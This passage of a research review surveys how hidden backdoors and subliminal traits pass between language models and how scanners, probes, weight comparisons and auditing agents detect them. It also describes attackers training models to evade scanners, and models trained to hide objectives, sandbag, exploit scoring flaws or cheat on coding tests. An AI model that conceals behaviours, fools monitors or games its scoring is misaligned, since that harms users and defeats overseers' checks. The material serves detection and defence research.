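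They also tried three other pairs of models, using one backdoor that allowed harmful requests and another that switched the answer to French. The table lists how often the students showed each behavior with and without the trigger.

| Teacher → student | Harmful answers, with / without trigger | French answers, with / without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% / 45.3% | 49.7% / 1.7% |
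| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | 25.3% / 5.1% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 20.7% / 21.1% | 68.6% / 3.3% |

Distillation made the Mistral student less likely to refuse in general, but the trigger made no difference, so the student had not inherited the harmful backdoor. It did inherit the French backdoor, although a different company had trained its starting weights. A backdoor can therefore pass between models that share no weights.

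*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms of distillation directly. The teachers refused at least 98.5 percent of prompts that contained a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7 percent of triggered prompts on average, compared with 2.2 percent before distillation. When students were instead trained to match the teachers' probabilities on 3,000 ordinary questions, a trigger made of common words worked 85.5 percent of the time in a 4-billion-weight Gemma model and 69.0 percent in a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model. In smaller Gemma and Qwen students, it worked 56.5 and 19.0 percent of the time, respectively.

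Even an invented word as the trigger reached 41.5 percent in the larger Gemma student, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of rare triggers in the earlier study. The new teachers were more thoroughly backdoored than most of the earlier ones, and refusing may be easier to pass on than answering harmful requests. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their conditions only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

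The student models refused in different words from the planted refusal, so a search for the exact sentence gave a success rate of zero for every student. A tester who relied on that search would have wrongly concluded that the behavior had not transferred. The result also suggests that backdoors that need one exact command, like those in coding agents, may be harder to inherit this way, but the study tested only refusals.

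### When the trigger is in the training data

Companies often collect their distillation prompts from public sources, where an attacker could add some that contain the trigger. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues studied this case in *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), using a rare two-letter string that made the teacher give a fixed refusal. They distilled teachers of 3 or 4 billion weights into smaller students of the same family with 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. To see whether students had learned that particular string, they also tested six other strings of the same length.

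| Student | Trigger at the end of the prompt: real / other strings | Trigger at a random place: real / other strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 95% / 44% | 16% / 19% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97% / 6% | 47% / 28% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 97% / 17% | 79% / 26% |

When no prompt contained the trigger, students in all three families responded to it no more than to the other strings. The attacker therefore needed access to the prompts. The end-of-prompt backdoor passed to the Qwen student with 150 triggered prompts but not with 60.

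Sumit and colleagues then trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using the planted refusal for the 150 triggered prompts and human-written answers for the rest. The Llama and Gemma students still refused 87 to 93 percent of the time when the trigger came at the end. They had learned the backdoor from the poisoned examples, so a clean teacher would not have protected a company that trained on them. The teacher mattered much more in Qwen, where the backdoor succeeded about 10 percent of the time without a teacher, 62 percent with the teacher's text and 95 percent with its probabilities as well.

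The trigger's position can also affect a student's backdoor differently from its teacher's. When the trigger came in the middle of a prompt, Gemma teachers that had learned it at the end still refused 44 to 89 percent of the time, but their students refused only 10 to 14 percent of the time. An auditor who knew the trigger but tried it only in the middle would have seriously underestimated what the students had learned.

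### Subliminal learning

A hidden preference that needs no trigger can pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher model in its system prompt to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student never received the system prompt, but when they asked for its favorite animal, it named the teacher's more often than before fine-tuning.

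Cloud and colleagues found a reliable effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's team found it for only four animals in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B. Other experiments have passed on preferences through computer code and written reasoning, and the trait can be as serious as general misalignment. Removing every mention of the trait from the data does not prevent the transfer.

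The pattern in the numbers seems to be specific to the model that wrote them. Shuffling the numbers removes the effect, and the effect usually doesn't appear when the student and teacher come from different starting models. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened the effect if it came from meaningful associations, such as the number nine with cats' nine lives. This suggests that the effect depends on accidental connections in the weights, which a student from the same starting model shares.

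Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that much of what the student learns is a shift in its internal activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in a similar direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they removed the corresponding direction from a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. The finding also explains why some traits don't transfer. If adding the direction to a model's activations does not make it favor an animal, training on the numbers generally doesn't either.

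### The theorem and its limits

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the small change that training made to the teacher. Let J be a matrix that lists how much each output used for distillation changes as each weight increases. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. In the linearized form given by Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, one training step moves the student's weights by an amount proportional to JᵀJΔ. With a learning rate η, the inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

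Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly toward the teacher, or at worst perpendicular to that direction, whatever inputs it trains on. If the teacher's change lowered its loss on some task, then to a first approximation the student's step won't raise the loss on that task.

For example, take a model with two weights and one output, where J = (1, 2) and the teacher has changed by Δ = (0.1, 0). The outputs differ by 0.1, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the student by (0.01, 0.02). The student's first weight moves toward the teacher's, and its second weight also changes, although the teacher's did not. If J were (0, 2), the teacher's change would not affect the output, and the student's weights would not move. If the two models started from different weights, each would have its own J, and the dot product of the student's step and the teacher's change would no longer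 be a square, so it could be negative.

The theorem covers a single small training step, while real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect continues over many steps, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that the teacher's training ignored. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, a 2026 analysis of the same setting, calls these ghost outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's spare outputs on images of pure noise.

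Over 100 runs, the students correctly identified an average of 55 percent of real digits without having trained on any, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. The gradients for matching the spare outputs and for reading digits were nearly orthogonal, with an average similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the small shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the students matched the spare outputs as well as before. A defender would need to know which trait to remove to use this fix.

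A student model may inherit less from a teacher's ordinary outputs than from its spare ones. Zhang and Chen trained a network that classified both digits and clothing to confuse trousers with sandals. They then trained a student to match its outputs on digits alone. In one small network, the student made the same confusion at about 41 percent of the teacher's rate. In two convolutional networks, a common design for images, the student picked up almost none of it.

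### How far subliminal learning reaches in language models

Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of low-rank adaptation. In their experiments, it was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect in any of three models after full fine-tuning. These results are reassuring for companies that train every weight, but adapters are very common.

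The word "artifact" may still be too strong. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced the effect by training only the table that turns tokens into numbers, even in models that had shown no sign of it under the usual method. They also developed a way to search for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. The search found a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 trials, and it worked on some datasets from which students had learned no preference. The trait can therefore be present in the data even when a student trained on it one way doesn't learn it. Replication results also differ for particular models. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe, who tuned their training settings for each model, got an 8-billion-parameter version to name the target animal almost every time.

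A student's system prompt can trigger an inherited preference. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. In one configuration, 97.9 percent of the student's answers about favorite animals mentioned wolves with the same prompt at test time. This fell to 13.0 percent with no system prompt and 0.9 percent with Qwen's default one. A test that used only the default prompt could have missed the preference.

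It is less clear that the two models must share their starting weights. Hu, Koyejo and Potts cite recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects. Mansurov and colleagues also trained a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen student on number sequences from a 1.7-billion-weight teacher that had been trained for a benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the student scored 56.3 percent, while a student with an ordinary teacher scored 47.4 percent. On GPQA, a harder science test, the scores were 29.8 and 28.3 percent, a difference of three questions out of 198. The ARC difference looks substantial but comes from a single training run.

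In the same study, number sequences passed on a refusal backdoor only when students were trained to match the teacher's output probabilities. Subliminal learning through text is thus mainly a concern for broad tendencies, such as a bias toward one company's products. A backdoor that leaves ordinary behavior unchanged has little effect on the text students learn from.

### Behaviors that appear only after a later step

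A hidden behavior can also be dormant in the base model and appear only when the user modifies the model, for example by fine-tuning it. The base model's loss on the planted response starts high, so it rarely produces that response, and the user's own training on clean data then lowers the loss. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, built models that behaved normally at release and turned harmful after ordinary fine-tuning, so testing the base models would not have revealed the behavior.

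Quantization, a form of compression, can do the same. In a simple version, the software rounds each weight w to s · round(w/s), where s is the spacing between the values it can store. With a spacing of 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore turn into the same quantized model, and some of them may behave well even if the quantized one does not. An attacker can publish one of these well-behaved models and wait for users to quantize it.

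Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, tested this on models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the models made none of the planted errors. After quantization, they swapped friend and enemy in up to 85 percent of cases. How well the attack worked with a different quantization method depended on the method and the model. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

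The attacker does not need access to the user's computer. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) also describes an attacker who uploads a model and has no control over what users do with it. In one respect, this attack is easier to catch than an ordinary backdoor. The errors in Dardini and colleagues' translation models appeared after quantization without any special input, so a tester who checked the quantized models on similar messages would probably have noticed them. But an attacker could also make the behavior depend on a trigger.

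Compilation is a less obvious risk. A deep-learning compiler turns a model into fast code for a particular chip, and often changes the order of the arithmetic. This can change the answer because computers round as they go. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, while 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0. Such differences are usually harmless, but a model can amplify them. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) used official, unmodified compilers and built models in which a trigger had no effect before compilation but worked afterward. They also found that compilation changed the output of popular models on some inputs, though nobody had attacked those models.

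A subverted compiler can add a backdoor to a clean model. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with ImpNet, which inserts the backdoor while the compiler is translating the model. Inspecting the training data, network design or published weights doesn't reveal the backdoor, because it isn't in any of them. An attack during conversion can leave the original file's fingerprint correct and its test results accurate, while the program that users run behaves differently. To rule this out, a developer has to test the final version with the same compression, compiler and hardware that users will have.

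### Backdoors in the network's design

Retraining every weight from scratch on clean data would remove a backdoor stored in the weights, but not one in the network's architecture, which is the code that specifies how the layers connect and what they compute. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) gave an image classifier an extra path that disrupts the output when the input contains a particular pattern. The part that detects the pattern has no trainable weights, so the backdoor remained after complete retraining.

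An attacker who can change only the architecture has less control over what the model does, because the attacker does not know what the new weights will be. An auditor can also read the backdoor, since it is in the code. Users can avoid the uploader's version of the architecture by loading the downloaded weights into a trusted implementation of the same design instead of running the code that came with the model.

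| Route | What must be shared for a behavior to pass | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, full or with an adapter | The base model's weights | Strong that it can happen; survival ranges from none to complete |
| Distillation on text, with no triggered prompts | No route found for a rare-trigger backdoor | Moderate; small models and mainly refusals |
| Distillation on probabilities | Most of a vocabulary, and usually prompts that contain parts of the trigger | Good; two groups and several model families |
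| Distillation with triggered prompts | The poisoned prompts, and sometimes the teacher's answers | Good for one kind of trigger in three families |
| Subliminal learning | Usually the starting weights, and often a similar system prompt | Strong that the effect exists; mixed on when it occurs |
| Activation by fine-tuning | The base model's weights, and training that activates the behavior | Limited |
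| Activation by quantization | The full-precision weights, and a suitable quantization method | Good in small models |
| Activation by an honest compiler | The weights, and compilation that changes the arithmetic in the right way | Limited, but includes widely used compilers |
| Insertion by a subverted compiler | The compiler; no weights | Demonstrated |
| Network architecture | The code that defines the network; no weights | Demonstrated in image classifiers |

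## Testing and scanning a model for hidden behaviors

A company that can't count on fine-tuning to remove a hidden behavior can try to find it instead. Since ordinary tests tend to miss such behavior, researchers have built scanners that search for triggers, monitors that track a model's internal activity, and tools that compare its weights with those of its base model. Several of these work well on backdoors made for research but are much less reliable against an attacker who knows how they work.

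### What ordinary tests can establish

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that a tester sees no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, so 10,000 clean results give 95 percent confidence that the model fails on less than 0.03 percent of inputs. But the bound covers only inputs drawn the same way as the test prompts. If a hidden behavior's trigger never appears in that kind of text, running more of those prompts won't reveal it.

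Guessing the trigger isn't practical either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible triggers of three tokens. At 1,000 tries a second, checking them all would take more than 30,000 years, and each extra token multiplies the time by 100,000. The count also leaves out triggers that aren't fixed strings, such as the length of an input.

A tester may not need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried random fragments of a five-token trigger on several backdoored models. A single token was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time in a Gemma model with 270 million weights. Three or more tokens often worked in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to fragments. An attacker can make fragments less effective by training the model to ignore inexact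 triggers.

Random prompting has also failed in a public contest. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and gave contestants the weights and a way to query the models. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon reports that having an automated assistant send the models a wide variety of prompts didn't quite work.

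### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for triggers in image classifiers by optimization. For each class t that the classifier can output, it looks for a mask m and a pattern δ that minimize

loss( f((1 − m)·x + m·δ), t ) + λ‖m‖,

where x is an ordinary image and f is the classifier. The first term is small when pasting the pattern onto the image makes the classifier answer t. The second term penalizes large patches. If nine classes each need a patch of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, somebody may have planted a shortcut to the tenth.

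The method is hard to apply to language models. A classifier might have ten possible outputs, and the defender can try each in turn, but a language model can write any text. Tokens are also discrete, so the search can't adjust them by small amounts as it can pixels.

Some scanners avoid the first problem by testing language models that act as classifiers. The procedure in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) ranks single tokens by how strongly they push the model toward a suspected class, then extends the best few. With a vocabulary of 100,000, keeping 100 candidates at each step would mean about 20 million checks for a three-token trigger instead of 10¹⁵. The shortcut works only if part of the trigger has some effect alone. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a related method, recovered triggers more accurately than older methods on tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Its lead was especially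 large for the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously".

Results are worse when the model writes freely. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made models answer harmful requests, label such requests as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one famous person. They assumed that a defender knows which behavior to worry about but has no training data or clean version of the model. They tried three gradient-based methods for finding a string of tokens that brings out the behavior.

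None of the three recovered a planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to answer harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. The search doesn't favor the trigger, because jailbreaks satisfy the same objective and there are many more of them. However, Hughes and colleagues found that some poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak, which could itself be a warning sign.

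A simpler method did much better. The researchers put the trigger on a list with about 24,000 random tokens, added each entry to about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often the behavior appeared. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. A defender wouldn't know the trigger in advance, but could find a one-token trigger such as "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary. They couldn't do the same for a phrase of several tokens.

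Triggers defined by meaning are harder to search for than triggers that are fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known planted action to its trigger, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The longest-running test of these methods was TrojAI, a US intelligence research program that started in 2020 and ran competitions on backdoored models it kept secret from the contestants. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls trigger reconstruction arguably the program's most successful approach, especially on larger models. It also describes today's largest language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

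### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrow the search by extracting training data from the model. Language models memorize some of what they train on, and a backdoored model tends to memorize its poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 settings for how it picks each token. The scanner then collects the strings that recur in the output.

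The scanner next looks for three signs that one of these strings is a trigger. For a candidate x, averaged over a few ordinary prompts, it computes

L(x) = γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div,

where γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part and a low total is suspicious. L_attn measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. Attention is the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes later ones, and the backdoored models handled their triggers almost separately from the surrounding text. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p. Twenty equally likely tokens give an entropy of 3.0, while a planted reply that the model is sure to produce gives nearly zero. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

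The scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to a set of ordinary questions. It flags the model if any candidate changes how similar the answers are to each other by more than a set amount, for example by turning every answer into the same sentence. For coding models, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models that had a fixed planted reply and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code, though one of the triggers looked nothing like the original. An earlier scanner that reconstructs the planted reply instead of the trigger detected fewer backdoors in every family where it finished within a day.

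The search requires no knowledge of the planted behavior, but the final check requires some. The check uses one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so a model that leaked a customer's data or subtly favored a product would require a third measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues also focused on fixed triggers.

The method depends on the model having memorized its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. That test used a single setting and texts of at most 30 tokens, so the full scanner might have found more. A backdoor made by editing a few neurons, as in Lazarus, has no poisoned examples to leak. A descendant may also have forgotten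 the examples during later clean training but kept the behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 of their 47 backdoored models themselves and scanned them without further clean training, so their results don't show how well the scanner finds inherited backdoors.

### Watching a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes an input. A linear probe uses them to detect whether a backdoor is active. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe computes the score w · h, where w can be the average activations on triggered prompts minus the average on clean ones. Suppose the triggered average is (3, 1) and the clean average is (1, 1), so w is (2, 0). An input with activations (2.8, 0.4) scores 5.6 and one with (1.1, 2.0) scores 2.2, so a threshold of 4 separates them.

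Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes on sleeper-agent models scored above 0.99, even when they were built from generic pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. This is encouraging, but choosing the pairs still requires some idea of the behavior to look for.

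Reese and colleagues trained probes on prompts they knew contained triggers. The probes' average AUROC was 0.998 for backdoors that acted immediately after the trigger and 0.865 for those that could act at any later point. A coding agent that encounters its trigger early in a task and runs the planted command much later could be closer to the second case.

A probe can detect a backdoor without identifying what controls it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German, and broke their activations into simpler components called features. Some features separated triggered prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, yet suppressing them rarely stopped the switch. Other features could stop it. A developer who suppressed the features a probe had found might therefore leave the backdoor working.

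A probe can't certify a model before deployment unless the tester already has prompts that contain the trigger, because it only reacts to inputs the model is processing. It is more useful as a monitor that stops an agent before it acts, but then its false alarm rate matters a great deal. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor set to flag about 10 percent of clean inputs. A company whose agents process 100,000 clean inputs a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily.

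Some monitors work for only one kind of planted behavior. *LoRAScan* (2026), a detector for backdoors in adapters, outperformed an older monitor that looks for unusually confident output. The older monitor did well on planted refusals, which tend to use predictable phrases, but poorly on harmful answers and negative opinions.

### Comparing a model with its base

If the base model is available, a defender can subtract its weights from the descendant's and examine only what changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this difference to look for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. For a changed weight matrix ΔW and a token k, the method computes

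σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where x(k) is the input that token k typically produces at that layer of the base. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to one particular word, the change should affect that word unusually strongly.

The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever it teaches. In two unrelated clean models, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ and standard deviation s in comparisons between clean fine-tuned models:

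z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

For example, a common word might score 5.0 in the suspect model where clean models average 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives z = 0.5. A rare word that scores 2.0 where clean models average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has z = 10, so it is much more suspicious despite its lower raw score. In one test with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

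Khilar tested 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the larger with 360 million weights. Each backdoor made the model agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14. Two of six clean models initially set off false alarms because their training settings differed from those of the reference models, but none did after Khilar rescaled the weight differences.

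It isn't clear that weight analysis will work on large models. Khilar cites earlier work on poisoned adapters that tested a weight-based detector. Its accuracy, measured on the same scale as AUROC, fell from a perfect 1.00 in models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 in models with 7 billion. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models with clean references and gets much worse on large ones.

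The difference can also reveal the planted behavior itself, not just its trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The best method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and translates them into words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the planted behavior ranked in the top ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, and they present the ranking as a way to compare methods, not as a finished detector.

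They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in a control model as in a backdoored one, so a high rank shows that the model has learned to recognize a word, but not necessarily that the word activates a backdoor. A defender still has to test whether each high-ranking word changes the model's behavior.

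*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a way to monitor a model while it runs by flagging inputs whose activations align unusually closely with the directions that fine-tuning added. Khilar reports that the method flagged 56 to 100 percent of triggered prompts and at most 1 percent of clean ones. Most of the backdoors made models comply with harmful requests.

All of these methods assume that the base is clean. Suppose the base's weights are θ + b, where b is a change that plants a backdoor, and the descendant's are θ + b + Δ. Subtracting the base's weights from the descendant's cancels b and leaves only Δ, so the comparison can't find a backdoor that the two models share.

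The same problem affects comparisons of output. *SpecGuard* (2026) checks for disagreement between a large model and the small draft model that proposes tokens to speed it up. When the draft model was clean, at most 0.3 percent of triggered prompts passed as normal. If the draft model has learned the same response to the trigger, the two models agree and the detector may miss the attack. A defender could choose a reference model from another developer, but independently trained models differ in many harmless ways, and their weights don't correspond closely enough to subtract one set from the other.

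### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior and another tries to work out what it is, which tests both the investigators and their tools. In a 2025 exercise organized by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. In another exercise that year, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

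Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human team with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors and was trained not to admit to it. For example, one subtly favored Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses about the behavior and succeeded if any was right.

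With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having a second model write many openings for the tested model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined activations helped with some models, but less than the best prompting tools. One of them, meant to steer the model toward honesty, lowered the rate to 22.3 percent, partly because it led models to produce false confessions.

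How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as which tool they used. Average success was 51.3 percent on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess. It fell to 22.2 percent on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger kind, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models. Nobody knows which of these cases a real hidden behavior would resemble.

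The agent also sometimes failed to recognize what its evidence meant. In one investigation, a tool detected the input and output formats of programming contests in the suspect model's processing, a strong hint that the model cheated on coding tests. The agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have done more with the same tools, so the benchmark probably understates what the tools can do.

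Some hidden behaviors in the benchmark's smaller models may be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the 14-billion-parameter models before trying a new auditing method. Only seven showed their hidden behavior on more than half of the relevant prompts and much more often than the original model did. The method worked on all seven, but that is little evidence of how well it would work on weaker behaviors.

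### What a positive result means

The false alarm rates for these methods are hard to compare, since some count models and others count prompts.

| Method | What the defender needs | Behaviors tested | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | A known behavior to look for and a list that includes the trigger | Harmful answers, false safety labels, negative opinions | Also finds jailbreaks |
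| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights and tokenizer | Fixed replies and insecure code | 0 of 13 models |
| Linear probes (Reese and colleagues) | Activations and labeled triggered prompts | Fixed phrases | Depends on the threshold |
| Trigger search in the weights (Khilar) | Weights, the clean base and about five clean fine-tuned models | Agreeing with wrong answers | 0 of 6 models after rescaling |
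| Run-time weight comparison (*Watch the Weights*) | Weights, the clean base and ordinary prompts | Mainly harmful answers | At most 1% of prompts |
| Investigator agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Chat access, plus activations for some tools | 14 tendencies | Not part of the score |

If backdoors are rare, most of the models a scanner flags can be clean, even when its false alarm rate is low. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 on a download site has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 95 percent of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 1 percent of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged models, about 9 percent, have a backdoor.

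The share of flagged models that actually have a backdoor depends on where the models came from. If 1 in 50 models from anonymous uploaders had a backdoor, about 66 percent of the flagged ones would have one. A second scanner with the same error rates would also help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In the 1-in-1,000 example, about 90 percent of the models that both scanners flagged would have a backdoor.

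In practice, scanners' mistakes probably aren't independent. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that these "natural trojans" can set off detectors. A clean model with such shortcuts could therefore fail several scans. The most convincing follow-up is to try the trigger that a scanner reports. If adding the reported phrase makes a coding model upload its user's passwords, the scanner's false alarm rate hardly matters, because the test has shown the harmful behavior directly.

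The published tests are also too small to establish a false-alarm rate as low as 1 percent. A scanner with no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a true rate of up to about 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For six clean models, the figure is about 39 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take roughly 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

### An attacker who knows the scanner

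The 95 percent in the example would have to come from tests on known backdoors, whose makers usually weren't trying to avoid that scanner. A real attacker can download a public scanner and check a model before releasing it. If the scanner misses 5 percent of backdoored models more or less at random, the attacker needs about 20 attempts on average to make one that passes. At $8 per attempt, which is what ProjectDiscovery spent on its finished model, this would cost about $160. The scanner would then miss every model this attacker released.

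A more capable attacker can include the scanner's score in the training loss, so that the model learns both the backdoor and how to pass the scan. Khilar did this by adding a penalty that grew with the trigger's score σ. The scanner found the triggers of both backdoors when there was no penalty, but found neither at any of the four penalty strengths tested. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. In all eight penalized models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it, though an attacker could then train against that method too.

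Petrowitsch and colleagues found that methods that compare outputs or activations on ordinary text failed when the researchers trained the model not to favor the backdoor's words on clean inputs. Methods that compare weights still worked in that case, but they failed when the researchers reordered the model's internal units, which changes the file but not what the model does. Reordering did not affect the output and activation methods, so using both kinds of method would catch an attacker who had prepared for only one. Reordering also makes the weights differ from the base's far more than fine-tuning normally would, which should look suspicious.

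Weak backdoors can be harder to detect. In the last TrojAI round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. When Reese and colleagues tried these detectors on 12 models whose backdoors had attack success rates below 95 percent, the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answered questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones.

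Some detectors are harder to evade. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* tested its monitor against three backdoors trained to avoid detection. Even when the training used a strong penalty, at most 16.5 percent of triggered inputs got past the monitor, probably because it combines evidence from every layer. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tested whether an attacker could avoid a scanner for coding models by planting fewer poisoned examples. The scanner could identify the planted code even when there were too few examples for the attack to work reliably. Both results cover only the evasions the researchers thought of, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can escape every efficient test.

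Defenders have an advantage in timing because they can recheck a downloaded model with scanners invented later, and the attacker can't change that copy. They can also keep some of their tests private, as TrojAI did. Until newer scanners exist, passing a public scan means much less than the published detection rate suggests. If 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, as in the earlier example, a model that passes a scanner with 95 percent detection has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of having one. If attackers who know the scanner reduce its detection rate to 20 percent, the chance is about 1 in 1,200, hardly lower than before the scan.

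## What can be proved about undetectable backdoors

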